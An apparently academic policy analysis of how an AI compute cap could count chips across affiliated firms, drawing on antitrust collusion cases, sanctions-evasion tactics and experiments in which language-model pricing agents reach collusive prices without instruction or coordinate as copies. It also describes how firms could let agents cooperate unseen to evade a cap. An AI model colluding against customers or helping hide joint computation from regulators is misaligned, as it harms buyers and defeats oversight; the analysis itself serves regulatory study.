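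In *Interstate Circuit v. U.S.* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema chain had sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients. He wanted them to make cheaper cinemas charge at least 25 cents for films that his chain had shown first. The distributors largely complied, though there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it with one another.

The Supreme Court inferred an agreement from these facts, but added that the government didn't strictly need one. It was enough that each distributor took part knowing that the others had been invited and that the plan depended on cooperation. The Court also noted that the distributors renewed the arrangement after learning that the others had joined, in a passage reprinted in the film trade paper Harrison's Reports (1939).

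*Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954) set a limit on such inferences. A new cinema six miles from downtown Baltimore asked each major distributor for first-run films, and all of them refused. The same companies had conspired over film releases before, but the Court upheld a jury verdict in their favor because each had a business reason to prefer downtown cinemas, which could draw on more than ten times as many customers. A jury may treat parallel conduct as evidence of agreement, but it is not itself an offense.

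*Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) applied this principle to the complaint that starts a lawsuit. Customers alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Court dismissed the complaint because each company had its own reasons to stay out, and the customers had alleged too little to suggest an agreement.

Courts call the extra evidence *plus factors*. The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) lists three main kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against a company's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

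*Interstate Circuit* would help an inference regulator once people knew what their agents were doing. If Elm's engineers saw the exchange with Quarry in their logs and let it continue, they would have accepted an invitation much as the distributors in that case did. It is hard to say that anyone at Elm accepted the invitation before someone there knew about the exchange.

This is less of a problem in contract law. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. A court might treat such a contract as an agreement between Quarry and Elm. But agents that swap partial answers without terms or payment may not have made a contract.

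### Shared pricing software

Two appeals courts have reached opposite results in cases about the same hotel software. Cendyn sells the software, which recommends room prices, and says hotels accept its recommendations 90% of the time. In the Ninth Circuit's *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (2025), guests sued Las Vegas Strip hotels that had started using the software at different times over about a decade.

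The guests in *Gibson* did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and on appeal they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves. The court upheld the dismissal because hotels that learn the same facts about customers can still compete. It compared the software to a market-research firm that several hotels might hire. In footnotes, the court said its analysis might change if Cendyn had shared the hotels' confidential information, and it left open whether a hotel restrains trade by giving software the final say over its prices.

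US antitrust agencies had wanted a broader rule. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) reports their argument that a software company can invite competitors to act together and that signing up can count as acceptance, even if the competitors never agree with one another directly. The Supreme Court declined to hear the Las Vegas case in April 2026.

In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar claim against casino hotels in Atlantic City. These guests did allege that the software pooled each hotel's private prices and occupancy with its competitors' before recommending a rate to each. They also alleged that between 2017 and 2019 occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. An empty room also costs a casino hotel gambling revenue, so keeping prices high seemed to go against the hotels' own interest.

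The court held only that the allegations were plausible enough for the case to continue. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the pooling of confidential data as an important difference between the two cases.

A cap could use the same distinction. Two laboratories that rent the same model from one provider are like the Las Vegas hotels, because no information passes between them. If the provider used one laboratory's unpublished results to answer the other's questions, it would link them, and they would be more like the Atlantic City hotels. The Third Circuit also thought it might not matter that the hotels adopted the software years apart, because an adaptive program could begin to coordinate them later. AI agents could likewise start cooperating long after the laboratories signed their contracts, so a regulator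 that reviewed only the contracts would miss the cooperation.

In November 2025, RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, proposed a settlement with the Justice Department (2025). The government had alleged that the software used landlords' private data to help them avoid competing. Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) reports that the company would pay no financial penalty.

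The settlement has separate rules for running the software and for training it, as Fenwick's *DOJ's RealPage Settlement* explains. RealPage could not use competitors' private data when recommending a rent, but it could train its models on such data once the data was at least a year old. An inference cap could draw a similar line, since two models that exchange results while running might form one running system, but two models do not form one just because they learned from the same old data.

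States have also begun to regulate pricing algorithms. Since December 2025, New York has forbidden landlords to knowingly or recklessly set rents based on recommendations from software that analyzes data from several landlords, so a case can succeed without proof that the landlords spoke to one another. A California law in force since January 2026 covers all industries but still mostly requires a conspiracy. It makes a conspiracy easier to allege, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. It also forbids anyone to coerce a business into adopting a price that a shared algorithm recommends.

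New York's approach is more useful for a cap because it names a specific practice that regulators can look for, which is easier than deciding what would count as an "agreement" by a machine.

### Experiments on pricing agents

Economists worried about algorithmic collusion well before language models could set prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published an experiment with Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from trial and error which action pays best. Two programs set prices in a simulated market over and over, with no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. The researchers measured how far profits rose above the competitive level:

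profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition, and 100% means the two firms earn as much as a monopoly would. The programs typically reached 70 to 90%. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the higher price. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this behavior, far more than most real markets would allow.

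Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. A 2020 version of the study estimated that margins rose by about 9% at adopting stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The increase began about a year after adoption, which suggests that the programs had to learn how to raise margins.

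*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that pricing agents built on language models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without any instruction to collude. Small differences in the wording of their instructions affected the prices. Agents told not to undermine profitability charged more than agents reminded that a lower price usually sells more. The agents set their prices partly to avoid starting a price war.

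In more recent experiments, the result depended on the number and kind of agents. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two agents that valued future profits raised prices by 22%. Three agents took longer to coordinate but raised prices by 36%. The increase fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Coordination broke down entirely when language models played against Q-learning programs.

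In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers repeatedly revised the agents' instructions to increase profit. The agents then coordinated more stably, including in markets they had not seen. A company could therefore produce collusion by revising its agents' instructions solely to increase profit.

Memory also seems to matter. A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) used GPT-6-Luna in five markets with two firms each. The competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price $1.93, and the researchers counted prices between $1.70 and about $2.32 as collusive. Three markets settled in that range. The researchers then continued each of the three for ten more periods in three different ways:

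| Agents in the three markets | Periods with both prices in the collusive range |
|---|---|
| Both original agents stayed | 30 of 30 |
| A fresh agent replaced one | 9 of 30 |
| Fresh agents replaced both | 1 of 30 |

Fresh replacement agents started near the highest price the experiment allowed, which was above what a monopoly would charge. A regulator who ordered a company to reset its agents might therefore end the coordination and still leave customers worse off.

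High prices alone do not prove collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how agents would react to one another, and that agents may also keep prices high because they misunderstand the market. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), language models in simulated auctions with many buyers and sellers ended up further from the competitive price than people did, but collusion was only one possible reason.

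One can tell the difference by changing one agent's behavior and seeing whether the other responds, as Calvano's team did. Aguirre's causal definition amounts to nearly the same test for computation. An auditor could replay part of Elm's work without Quarry's messages and check whether the results change.

These experiments concern prices and output, and prices make coordination unusually easy because every firm can see them. The experiments are good evidence that agents can reach a joint result without anyone having agreed to it, but weaker evidence that unrelated agents would pool their computing power.

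### Why copies of one model are different

People can sometimes coordinate without communicating by choosing whatever stands out. If two friends lose each other in a strange city, both may go to the main station. Economists call such a choice a *focal point*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) analyzes how players find one, which is easier if the same things stand out to both. Two copies of one model learned from the same data, so they should find focal points more easily.

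AI agents may also coordinate by using the knowledge that they are copies of each other. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gave models coordination games and told some of them that their partner was a copy and others that it was a person. Models that expected a copy were much more likely to reason about which answer both players would find obvious. The effects differed considerably between models that reason at length before answering and those that don't.

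This makes similar behavior poor evidence of an agreement. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 9% chance that two laboratories have agreed to cooperate, and then sees both make the same unusual choice. The probabilities here are invented for illustration:

| | Different models | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the same choice if they agreed | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the same choice if they did not | 1% | 80% |
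| Chance of an agreement after seeing the choice | About 90% | About 10% |

If two AI agents make the same choice, that is strong evidence of coordination when they run different models but almost none when they are copies of the same model, because copies would probably have made the same choice anyway.

Yet the effect on others may be the same as if they had agreed. For example, a customer may face the same high price from every seller whether or not anyone planned it. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) treats correlated algorithms as a separate route to tacit collusion, meaning coordination without an agreement.

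Two hotels can raise prices together by making the same choice, but two clusters trying to pool computation may do the same work twice if they make the same choice. To divide a search for new drugs without communicating, the copies would have to choose different molecules. Language models seem to be bad at this. According to the survey of earlier research in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), they kept giving similar answers in games that rewarded different ones, whereas people adjusted.

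Copies could still divide work without communicating if they all followed an obvious rule, such as taking the part of the list that matches the first letter of their operator's name. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that sold several products divided the market among themselves. But a divided search produces a combined result only if someone collects the answers, and a regulator is more likely to notice that step than a shared way of thinking.

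Copies of a model also don't always act alike. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) ran five competing firms on GPT-4. The four largest, with 95% of the market, produced less than predicted under competition, while the smallest produced more. Each copy's behavior depended partly on its firm's position, so it would be a mistake to assume that all copies of a model follow one plan.

### Three possible rules

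Legislators could keep requiring an agreement, presume that agents act in concert if they exchange tasks or messages, or count identical models together whether or not they have any contact. The table shows how many H100s each rule would count as one system.

| Situation | Agreement required | Concert presumed from exchanges | Identical models counted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarry's and Elm's agents trade partial answers, but no person agreed | 60,000 and 80,000 separately | 140,000, unless the companies rebut it | 140,000, but only if they use the same model |
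| Quarry and Elm run one model on the same problem and exchange nothing | 60,000 and 80,000 separately | 60,000 and 80,000 separately | 140,000 |
| A hundred unrelated firms each serve their own customers with one model on 2,000 chips | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 200,000 |

Keeping the agreement requirement is fairest to operators, who can comply by controlling what their staff agree to. But it misses the first situation, the one that most clearly produces a system above the cap. It also gives companies a reason not to know what their agents are doing. A company that wanted to cooperate with a rival could give its agents broad instructions, let them find the rival's agents and avoid reading the logs.

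*Interstate Circuit* suggests a partial remedy. The law could treat an operator as having agreed if it knows that its agents are working with another firm's and lets them continue. The law would then have to require large operators to check what their agents are doing. Judge Markey's objection in the Hunt case, that people can't act in concert without knowing it, would be much weaker. The remedy is only partial because a joint computation could finish before anyone checked.

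Presuming that companies act in concert when their agents exchange messages would cover Quarry and Elm without proof of what anyone knew. The main drawback is that agents may constantly exchange messages with unrelated parties. If Quarry's agent buys a translation from one company and a weather forecast from another, neither purchase should cause the companies' chips to be counted together. Without a limit, the presumption could also spread from Quarry to Elm to Elm's suppliers, until it covered much of the industry.

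The presumption should therefore apply only to substantial, repeated exchanges on a shared task, and count only the chips working on that task. If Elm used 10,000 of its chips for Quarry's problem and the rest for its own customers, the joint system would have 70,000 chips and stay within the cap. Operators would also need some protection from sabotage, because a competitor could send useful work to Elm's agents to push Elm over the limit. Giving operators a short time to disconnect after a warning would help, though it would also let a real joint project run that much longer.

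Counting identical models together would be the simplest rule to state and the only one that covers silent coordination, but it would also do the most damage. The hundred firms in the table would be at twice the cap, even though none could see the others' usage and they would have no way to decide who should switch off chips. With an open-weight model, nobody may know how many copies are running. Slight retraining would also defeat the rule. Even the identical-strategies rule for futures traders doesn't combine strangers' positions.

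The second rule seems the best of the three for an inference cap. It would miss copies that coordinate without communicating, but that matters less for computing than for prices, because separate clusters usually need to exchange data before they can work as one system. The regulator would still have to tell a shared task from an ordinary purchase, and the operators who keep the records of those exchanges may have good reason to describe every shared task as a purchase.

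## Avoidance and proof

A company can try to escape an aggregated limit by lawfully restructuring so that the rule no longer covers it, which lawyers call *avoidance*, or by hiding the facts that would bring it within the rule, which they call *evasion*. Legislators can address avoidance by writing a better definition, but evasion has to be proved, and the suspected company usually has the records.

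### Stakes just below a line

In June 2025 Meta paid about $15 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The stake carries no votes, according to *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (Axios, 2025). *Meta's US$14.8b Scale AI deal latest test of data partnerships* (Godoy, 2025) explains that US antitrust regulators did not have to review the deal because it gave Meta no controlling stake. They could still investigate it if they thought Meta had structured it to avoid a review.

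Under US merger rules, Meta's lack of votes in Scale mattered more than the size of its 49% stake. Control of a corporation depends on voting shares or the power to name directors, so Meta would not have controlled Scale even with 60% of the shares if none of them carried votes. An inference cap that defined control only by votes would have the same gap. A developer could pay for most of a company that owns a cluster, take nonvoting shares and get use of the chips through a contract.

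Sanctions provide more evidence of how owners react to a 50% line. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes the property of people on its lists. Under its 50 Percent Rule, it also freezes a company's property if listed people together own half or more of the company. The law firm Davis Polk explains that controlling a company through a smaller stake did not trigger the rule.

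In 2018 OFAC listed En+, a Russian energy and metals group, because the businessman Oleg Deripaska owned or controlled it. According to Reed Smith's *OFAC Announces Its Intention To Remove Sanctions On Rusal* (2019), he agreed to cut his stake from 70% to 44.95%. OFAC lifted the sanctions on En+ in January 2019. BOFIT (2019), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, notes that some of his holdings went to the Russian bank VTB.

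OFAC made the reduction a condition of lifting the sanctions, so The Insider, an investigative news outlet, is only partly fair in describing it as a way around the rule. En+ Group lists further conditions, including an end to Deripaska's control and a majority of independent directors. OFAC could demand these because it was negotiating with one company that badly wanted the sanctions lifted. A compute regulator overseeing hundreds of operators would find it harder to write separate terms for each.

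Nobody appears to have counted how many owners keep their stakes just below 50%. The closest research is Nicolazzo and Anastasio's *Framing and detecting EU targeted sanctions evasion and circumvention techniques* (2024), which traced links between European companies and people or organizations under sanctions over Russia's war in Ukraine. Those people and organizations held more than 50% of 1,871 European companies and between 25% and 50% of another 819, including stakes held by companies they helped to run. These figures describe ownership in December 2021, before the full-scale invasion, so they can't show how many of the 819 stakes had been deliberately reduced.

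Nicolazzo and Anastasio also followed eight ownership changes up to September 2022. They describe no case in which the owner kept a stake just under half. The shares went to relatives, business partners and trustees, or to new companies whose real owners were hard to identify. Eight cases are too few to show how common each method is, but they suggest that an owner who leaves the register and still gives orders may be a bigger problem for a compute regulator than one who keeps 49%.

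### Transfers on paper

OFAC's *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (2026) covers owners who give up property only on paper. Vladimir Potanin, a Russian billionaire, transferred a Cypriot company to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each for the benefit of one of his young children. OFAC concluded that he still had an interest in the foundations and stopped them from moving money through US banks. In another case, a sanctioned man put his private jet into a trust for his wife and kept flying in it.

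OFAC's warning signs include a price that no unrelated buyer would have agreed to, a transfer to a relative, a transfer close to the date of the owner's listing, and the old owner's continued involvement. No sign is decisive, and officials weigh all the circumstances.

An inference cap could apply the same signs to companies that leave a group around the time the cap takes effect. Suppose the firm with 300,000 H100s sells one of its four subsidiaries to a former executive for a nominal price but keeps choosing what that subsidiary's chips run. The law could presume that the subsidiary still belongs to the group. A sale at market price to an unrelated buyer who then takes over job scheduling would rebut the presumption.

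### Getting the benefit without buying the company

License-and-hire deals, which transfer a team and the use of its technology but not the company, avoid the question of ownership. One example is Microsoft's deal with Inflection, which the news outlet EnterpriseAM values at $650 million. Antitrust officials worry about such deals because a competitor may stop competing even though it still exists as a company. Under an inference cap, the deals matter only if they also let the buyer use more chips.

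Leasing is the more likely way around a cap. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* reports that the two Chinese companies leased data centers in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese operators. A shareholder register would not connect either company to those chips. To count them, a cap would have to apply to whoever gets the computing power, as the US rule on remote access does.

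### The Singapore subsidiaries

In 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged links to the Chinese military. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, the sales were legal because US controls apply to named companies and places, which included neither Singapore nor the subsidiaries. OpenAI said, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." Anthropic's ownership test would exclude such subsidiaries.

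Export law is also hard to apply to this kind of sale because the customer never receives the model. Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, told Fortune (2026) that sending queries to a model is not the same as exporting it.

The suppliers could identify the parent companies without an investigation, but the law left a gap. Under an inference cap, the search for an ultimate parent used in merger review would close that gap, because a subsidiary's country does not affect the search.

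The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares the Singapore sales with the spyware trade. In 2013 dozens of countries agreed to control spyware exports, but some states never joined and others enforced the agreement loosely. When one country tightened its rules, vendors opened subsidiaries elsewhere. QuaDream, an Israeli vendor restricted by export controls, used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European customers. The think tank recommends that AI companies check ownership throughout the chain of resellers and customers. It also wants regulators to track key people, because spyware founders and staff often reappear at new companies.

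Spyware vendors are a better comparison for data center customers than for data centers themselves. A spyware vendor can move by registering a company in another country, whereas a cluster at the cap draws about 100 megawatts and takes time to build. But a developer can rent a cluster that already exists abroad. A national cap would therefore have to cover foreign chips that domestic companies use, or a developer could use its full allowance at home and rent the same amount again abroad.

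Tracking people would help expose shell companies, but AI researchers often change employers. Two laboratories that have employed the same engineers may have nothing else in common, so shared staff should only be a reason to ask questions.

### Linking accounts to one operator

Anthropic has accused Alibaba of using false accounts to extract the abilities of its model Claude through *distillation*, which means training one model on another's answers. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports, from a letter to two US senators, that Anthropic counted more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

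On these figures, each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day, which would not look unusual for a busy programmer. The total is a different matter. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, and each token took the 560 trillion operations that Aguirre estimates for the original GPT-4, the combined rate would be:

28,800,000 exchanges ÷ 45 days ≈ 7.4 exchanges per second

7.4 × 1,000 × 5.6 × 10^14 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s

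That is only 4% of Aguirre's cap but four times his reporting threshold. The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the length of the exchanges and the computation behind them are not public. The accounts also might not form one system under the causal definition, since the answers were apparently collected as training data rather than fed into one another. But a customer who combined the answers as they arrived could hide a large system in the same way.

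In February 2026 Anthropic had made similar allegations against three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains in outline how it linked about 24,000 accounts to them:

| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing; request data that led to specific researchers |
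| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, technical infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Independent customers might also switch to a better model, but probably not in such similar proportions. Shared payments and matching times also helped prove that the Hunts traded soybeans together.

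Anthropic has an interest in the outcome because it wants tighter export controls, and its description of the evidence is too brief for an outsider to check. A regulator that could order a company to switch off chips would have to see the underlying logs and let the company challenge them.

Resellers make the evidence harder to interpret. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. Shared payment details would link all the accounts to the reseller, but not to one developer. A regulator that counted the whole network as one operator would add up unrelated customers' use, while counting each account separately would miss the developer. Resellers would therefore have to record who their customers are, as the Atlantic Council proposes.

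### Gaps in ownership registers

A register of *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control a company, should make it easier to find a common parent. The United States had planned one under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report their owners. If the firm with 300,000 H100s set up its four subsidiaries in Delaware, the federal register would not show their common parent.

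Where registers exist, they are often wrong. The Czech campaign group Rekonstrukce státu (2023) found that the country's register properly recorded only 35% of Russian or sanctioned owners. Russia has removed ownership details from the public records of many sanctioned companies. OpenSanctions (2025) shows one holding company's extract, which still indicates two owners but no longer names them. Under a 2025 EU decision, officials may presume that the older data is still accurate unless better data exists, so the deletion does not help the owners.

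Ownership percentages are particularly unreliable. *Down the ownership chain* (OpenSanctions, 2026) describes a new label in OpenSanctions' database for companies that sanctioned people own, directly or through other companies. The label has no 50% threshold because reliable figures are rare in most of the countries that matter. A compute regulator would have the same trouble applying a 50% test abroad. It could ask about any recorded stake and require the operator to prove the percentage. The suspended Affiliates Rule similarly requires exporters to get a license when they can't verify a listed owner's share.

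Disclosure rules can also drive owners to tax havens. *Why Sanctions Failed to Restrain Russia's Oligarchs* (Gelfand, 2026) describes a study by Jinhwan Kim and colleagues of 71 companies controlled by oligarchs. The researchers combined several data sources and found about 1,800 affiliates in 100 countries. The oil company Rosneft named 22 subsidiaries in its annual report, but the researchers found 632. Sanctioned firms in EU countries with ownership disclosure rules increased their number of tax-haven subsidiaries by 55% to 200% compared with sanctioned firms not subject to those rules. Kim proposes that countries adopt the same disclosure requirements.

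A compute regulator has an advantage over sanctions officials because an operator needs chips as well as a company. The regulator could refuse permission to run a large cluster until the operator names its owners, even if the owners are in a country that keeps their names secret.

### Customer checks and reports

Cloud providers already record which chips each customer rents and for how long, for billing. A customer can use a false name more easily than it can hide how many chips it paid for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring based on these records as possible today. But each provider has records only of its own customers, and none has records of the chips that a company runs in its own buildings.

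The drug company that rents from both Quarry and Elm would therefore pass both providers' checks, and only a regulator with reports from both would see that it exceeds the cap. The reports would have to identify the customer's ultimate parent, or the company could rent through two subsidiaries with different names.

A 2023 US executive order provides some precedent for such reports. It required reports on computing clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second, the same figure as Aguirre's cap, and had fast internal networks. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari considers the order evidence that officials can run a reporting system, but points out that nobody tested the reports against operators who wanted to deceive. AI laws generally still rely on companies' own figures for computation.

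The reporting threshold should be far below the cap. If providers reported every customer with 1,000 H100s or more, someone who wanted 100,000 without being reported would need more than 100 false customers. At an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, each would pay about $1.4 million a month. These customers would be much harder to disguise than 25,000 small accounts, because banks and providers examine payments of that size more closely.

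Reports also give the regulator a simpler case to prove. Showing that two companies secretly share one system may take years, but a missing or false report can be an offense in itself. Presumptions, like those in the UK's takeover rules, help in a similar way if the law specifies what evidence will rebut them. Otherwise, an honest operator might have to prove that no secret agreement exists.

### Bright lines and open standards

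A *bright line* is a fixed test, such as 50% ownership. Under an *open standard*, officials weigh the facts, as OFAC now does when it suspects a sham.

| | Bright line | Open standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low for each case if the ownership records are reliable | High, because officials and companies must investigate doubtful cases |
| Certainty | Operators can usually work out the answer in advance | Operators may have to guess or ask for a ruling |
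| Ease of evasion | An owner can keep 49% or take nonvoting shares | The structure matters less, but concealment can still work |

Davis Polk argues that OFAC's guidance weakens the 50 Percent Rule, which companies had relied on because it was clear. Many warning signs have innocent explanations. Rich people have ordinary reasons to put assets in trusts for their children, and an owner who honestly sells because of sanctions will naturally sell close to the listing date. The firm also complains that OFAC gives no examples of how to clear up a suspicion.

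In June 2025 OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco investment firm, about $216 million for managing a sanctioned oligarch's money through his nephew. Davis Polk says companies in this line of cases had relied on legal advice based on the 50 Percent Rule. That seems a weak defense for GVA if, as OFAC found, it knew the nephew was acting for the oligarch, though it is a better one for a company that merely missed a warning sign.

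A cautious bank can turn away a customer who might be under sanctions, but an operator under an inference cap can't easily do the same with its own sister company. If the operator doesn't know whether certain chips count toward the cap, it may leave them idle even when using them would be lawful. That is a strong reason to use a bright line for everyday counting. The regulator could keep the open standard for suspected shams and give operators binding answers in advance.

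Two ownership thresholds would also work better than one, with the lower one triggering disclosure. If owners had to disclose any stake of 10% or more, a developer that stopped at 49% to avoid being counted would still appear in the regulator's records. Officials could then check whether it decides what the chips run. A developer could avoid disclosure by stopping at 9%, but it would give up most of its investment.

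### Would evasion be obvious?

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect bad-faith evasion to be "particularly obvious" because few companies work at the frontier, by their estimate five to ten in the United States. An open standard also takes less work to apply to ten companies than to a thousand, so their argument supports giving officials some discretion over the largest developers.

The cases from 2025 and 2026 partly support them. When news of Meta's investment broke, many commentators suggested that the company had chosen the structure to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to Axios' *Meta's big AI deal could invite antitrust scrutiny* (2025). Suppliers also knew about the Singapore subsidiaries. But both arrangements were apparently lawful, so noticing them was not enough.

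Having few possible culprits makes an investigation easier, but it doesn't make hidden use obvious. Anthropic had to compare network addresses, payments and request data to identify its suspects in the case of the false accounts, even though they were large, well-known developers.

An inference cap would also cover more operators than their proposal, which has a spending test of $1 billion a year. Epoch AI estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier chips, enough for about 200 systems at the cap if each chip were as fast as an H100. Epoch could not trace 4.5 million of those chips to an owner, and these alone could supply 45 systems. As chips get faster, each system will need fewer of them.

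More important, breaking a limit on speed is cheap if it is done briefly. At the same assumed price of $2 an hour, 100,000 H100s cost about $1.75 billion for a year but only $34 million for a week. A company far too small to meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could rent that many chips for one short project. It might have no history in AI, and the project could be over before anything unusual appeared in its accounts.

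Their argument works better for the companies that rent out the chips. Many businesses could afford a week's rental, but far fewer hosts have 100,000 connected H100s to rent out, and those hosts would know that such a customer was exceptional. The argument is weaker if a customer divides the order among many hosts, because each would see an ordinary rental. The evasion would become obvious only after somebody added the rentals together.

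## A trial rule applied to one example

A regulator with reports from every operator still needs a rule for adding them up. The author constructed the rule below by putting tests from the laws already described into one sequence. No legislature has adopted it.

1. Identify the operator, meaning the company that decides what the chips in a running system do.
2. Climb to the operator's ultimate parent, treating half of the votes as control, as US merger review does for corporations. List every company below that parent.
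3. Add any company under the parent's de facto control. Following the EPA's 2018 definition, this means that the parent can decide how many chips the company uses and what they connect to.
4. Add anyone acting in concert with these companies, meaning anyone who has agreed, formally or informally, to run the system with them. As with the UK's takeover presumptions, assume an agreement if the parties repeatedly exchange substantial work on a shared task, unless they can show otherwise. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each party added.
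5. Keep only linked work, meaning chips whose results can affect the system's later outputs. This is Aguirre's causal definition.
6. Add up the remaining chips, counting each one once, and compare the sum with the cap.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) offers some support for the concert step. It would let one "developer" cover several legal entities in a formal partnership, so that companies can't stay below a threshold by splitting up. But its principles cover the cost and computation of developing a model, not the speed at which it runs. Its definition is also narrower than the one in securities law, which covers unwritten understandings as well.

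### Five firms and one project

Suppose company P runs a fleet of AI agents on a research project, and three other companies contribute to it. The cap is 100,000 H100s, or about 10^20 FLOP/s.

| Company | Relationship to P | H100s | What they run |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | | 45,000 | Consumer chats on 35,000, the agent fleet on 10,000 |
| A | Wholly owned by P | 30,000 | Consumer chats |
| B | Owned half by P and half by another company, R | 20,000 | Work linked to P's fleet |
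| C | P has a 49% stake without votes and hosts C's chips | 30,000 | Work linked to P's fleet |
| D | Independent, but licenses P's model | 45,000 | The same project, shared with P |

B, C and D exchange partial results with P's fleet all day. The chats do not affect the fleet or one another. P's hosting contract lets P decide how many chips C uses and what they connect to. Without that term, C would not be under P's de facto control, because a test based on hosting alone would make every cloud company count all its customers' chips as its own.

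The next table adds the tests one at a time, starting with the 80% ownership threshold from tax law. The trial rule uses all the tests in the last row and counts only linked chips, which gives a total of 105,000.

| Tests applied | Companies counted | All their chips | Linked chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% ownership | P, A | 75,000 | 10,000 |
| 50% of votes | P, A, B | 95,000 | 30,000 |
| 50% of votes, de facto control | P, A, B, C | 125,000 | 60,000 |
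| 50% of votes, de facto control, acting in concert | P, A, B, C, D | 170,000 | 105,000 |

Moving from 80% to 50% adds B's 20,000 chips but doesn't put P over the cap in either column. Adding C puts P over if there is no link test, because the total rises from 95,000 to 125,000. But 65,000 of those chips are used to answer consumers' questions, and P could comply by switching off 25,000 of them without slowing the research project.

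With a link test, P, B and C together have 60,000 chips on the project, which is lawful. Adding D's 45,000 puts the total 5,000 over the cap. This is a breach under the trial rule, but the companies can end it by disconnecting 5,000 chips from the project. Without a link test, they would have to switch off 70,000.

Real AI companies are much larger than P. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. Even without counting its affiliates, OpenAI would have had more than 17 times the permitted number, so the choice between an 80% and a 50% test would not have mattered.

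The precision of the arithmetic could also change the result. The example assumes 16 bits, but Epoch compares chips by their speed at 8 bits, at which an H100 performs almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At that speed, about 50,000 H100s would reach the cap, and the project would exceed it as soon as C's chips were counted.

### Counting the joint venture at half

In the example, all of B's chips count toward P, although P owns only half of B. If a cap used the equal split that the European Commission (2008) applies to a joint venture's turnover, only 10,000 of B's chips would count toward P.

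Without a link test, the last three totals would fall to 85,000, 115,000 and 160,000, and P would still exceed the cap in the same rows. With a link test, the final total would fall from 105,000 to 95,000, making the project lawful even though it still ran on 105,000 chips. If four companies controlled B jointly, P would count only 5,000 of B's chips, for a total of 90,000. A group could lower its total by adding partners, which is a good reason to count B in full.

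Full counting also affects B's other parent, R. Suppose R runs its own fleet of 70,000 chips on a different project. Without a link test, R's total is 90,000 because it includes B's 20,000 chips, even though B does nothing for R's fleet. With the test, R's system has 70,000 chips, because B's chips count only in the system they serve.

B could also move 8,000 of its chips from P's project to R's. P's project would then have 97,000 and R's 78,000, both lawful. No chip would be idle, and each system would be the size its operator reported.

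The outcome would be different if B exchanged results with both fleets. Work from R's fleet could then affect P's through B, so the two projects would form one system of 175,000 chips. If B sent results to both fleets but received none, the fleets would remain separate, but B's chips would count in full toward each, for totals of 105,000 and 90,000. The rule counts each chip once per system because the same computation can contribute to two systems.

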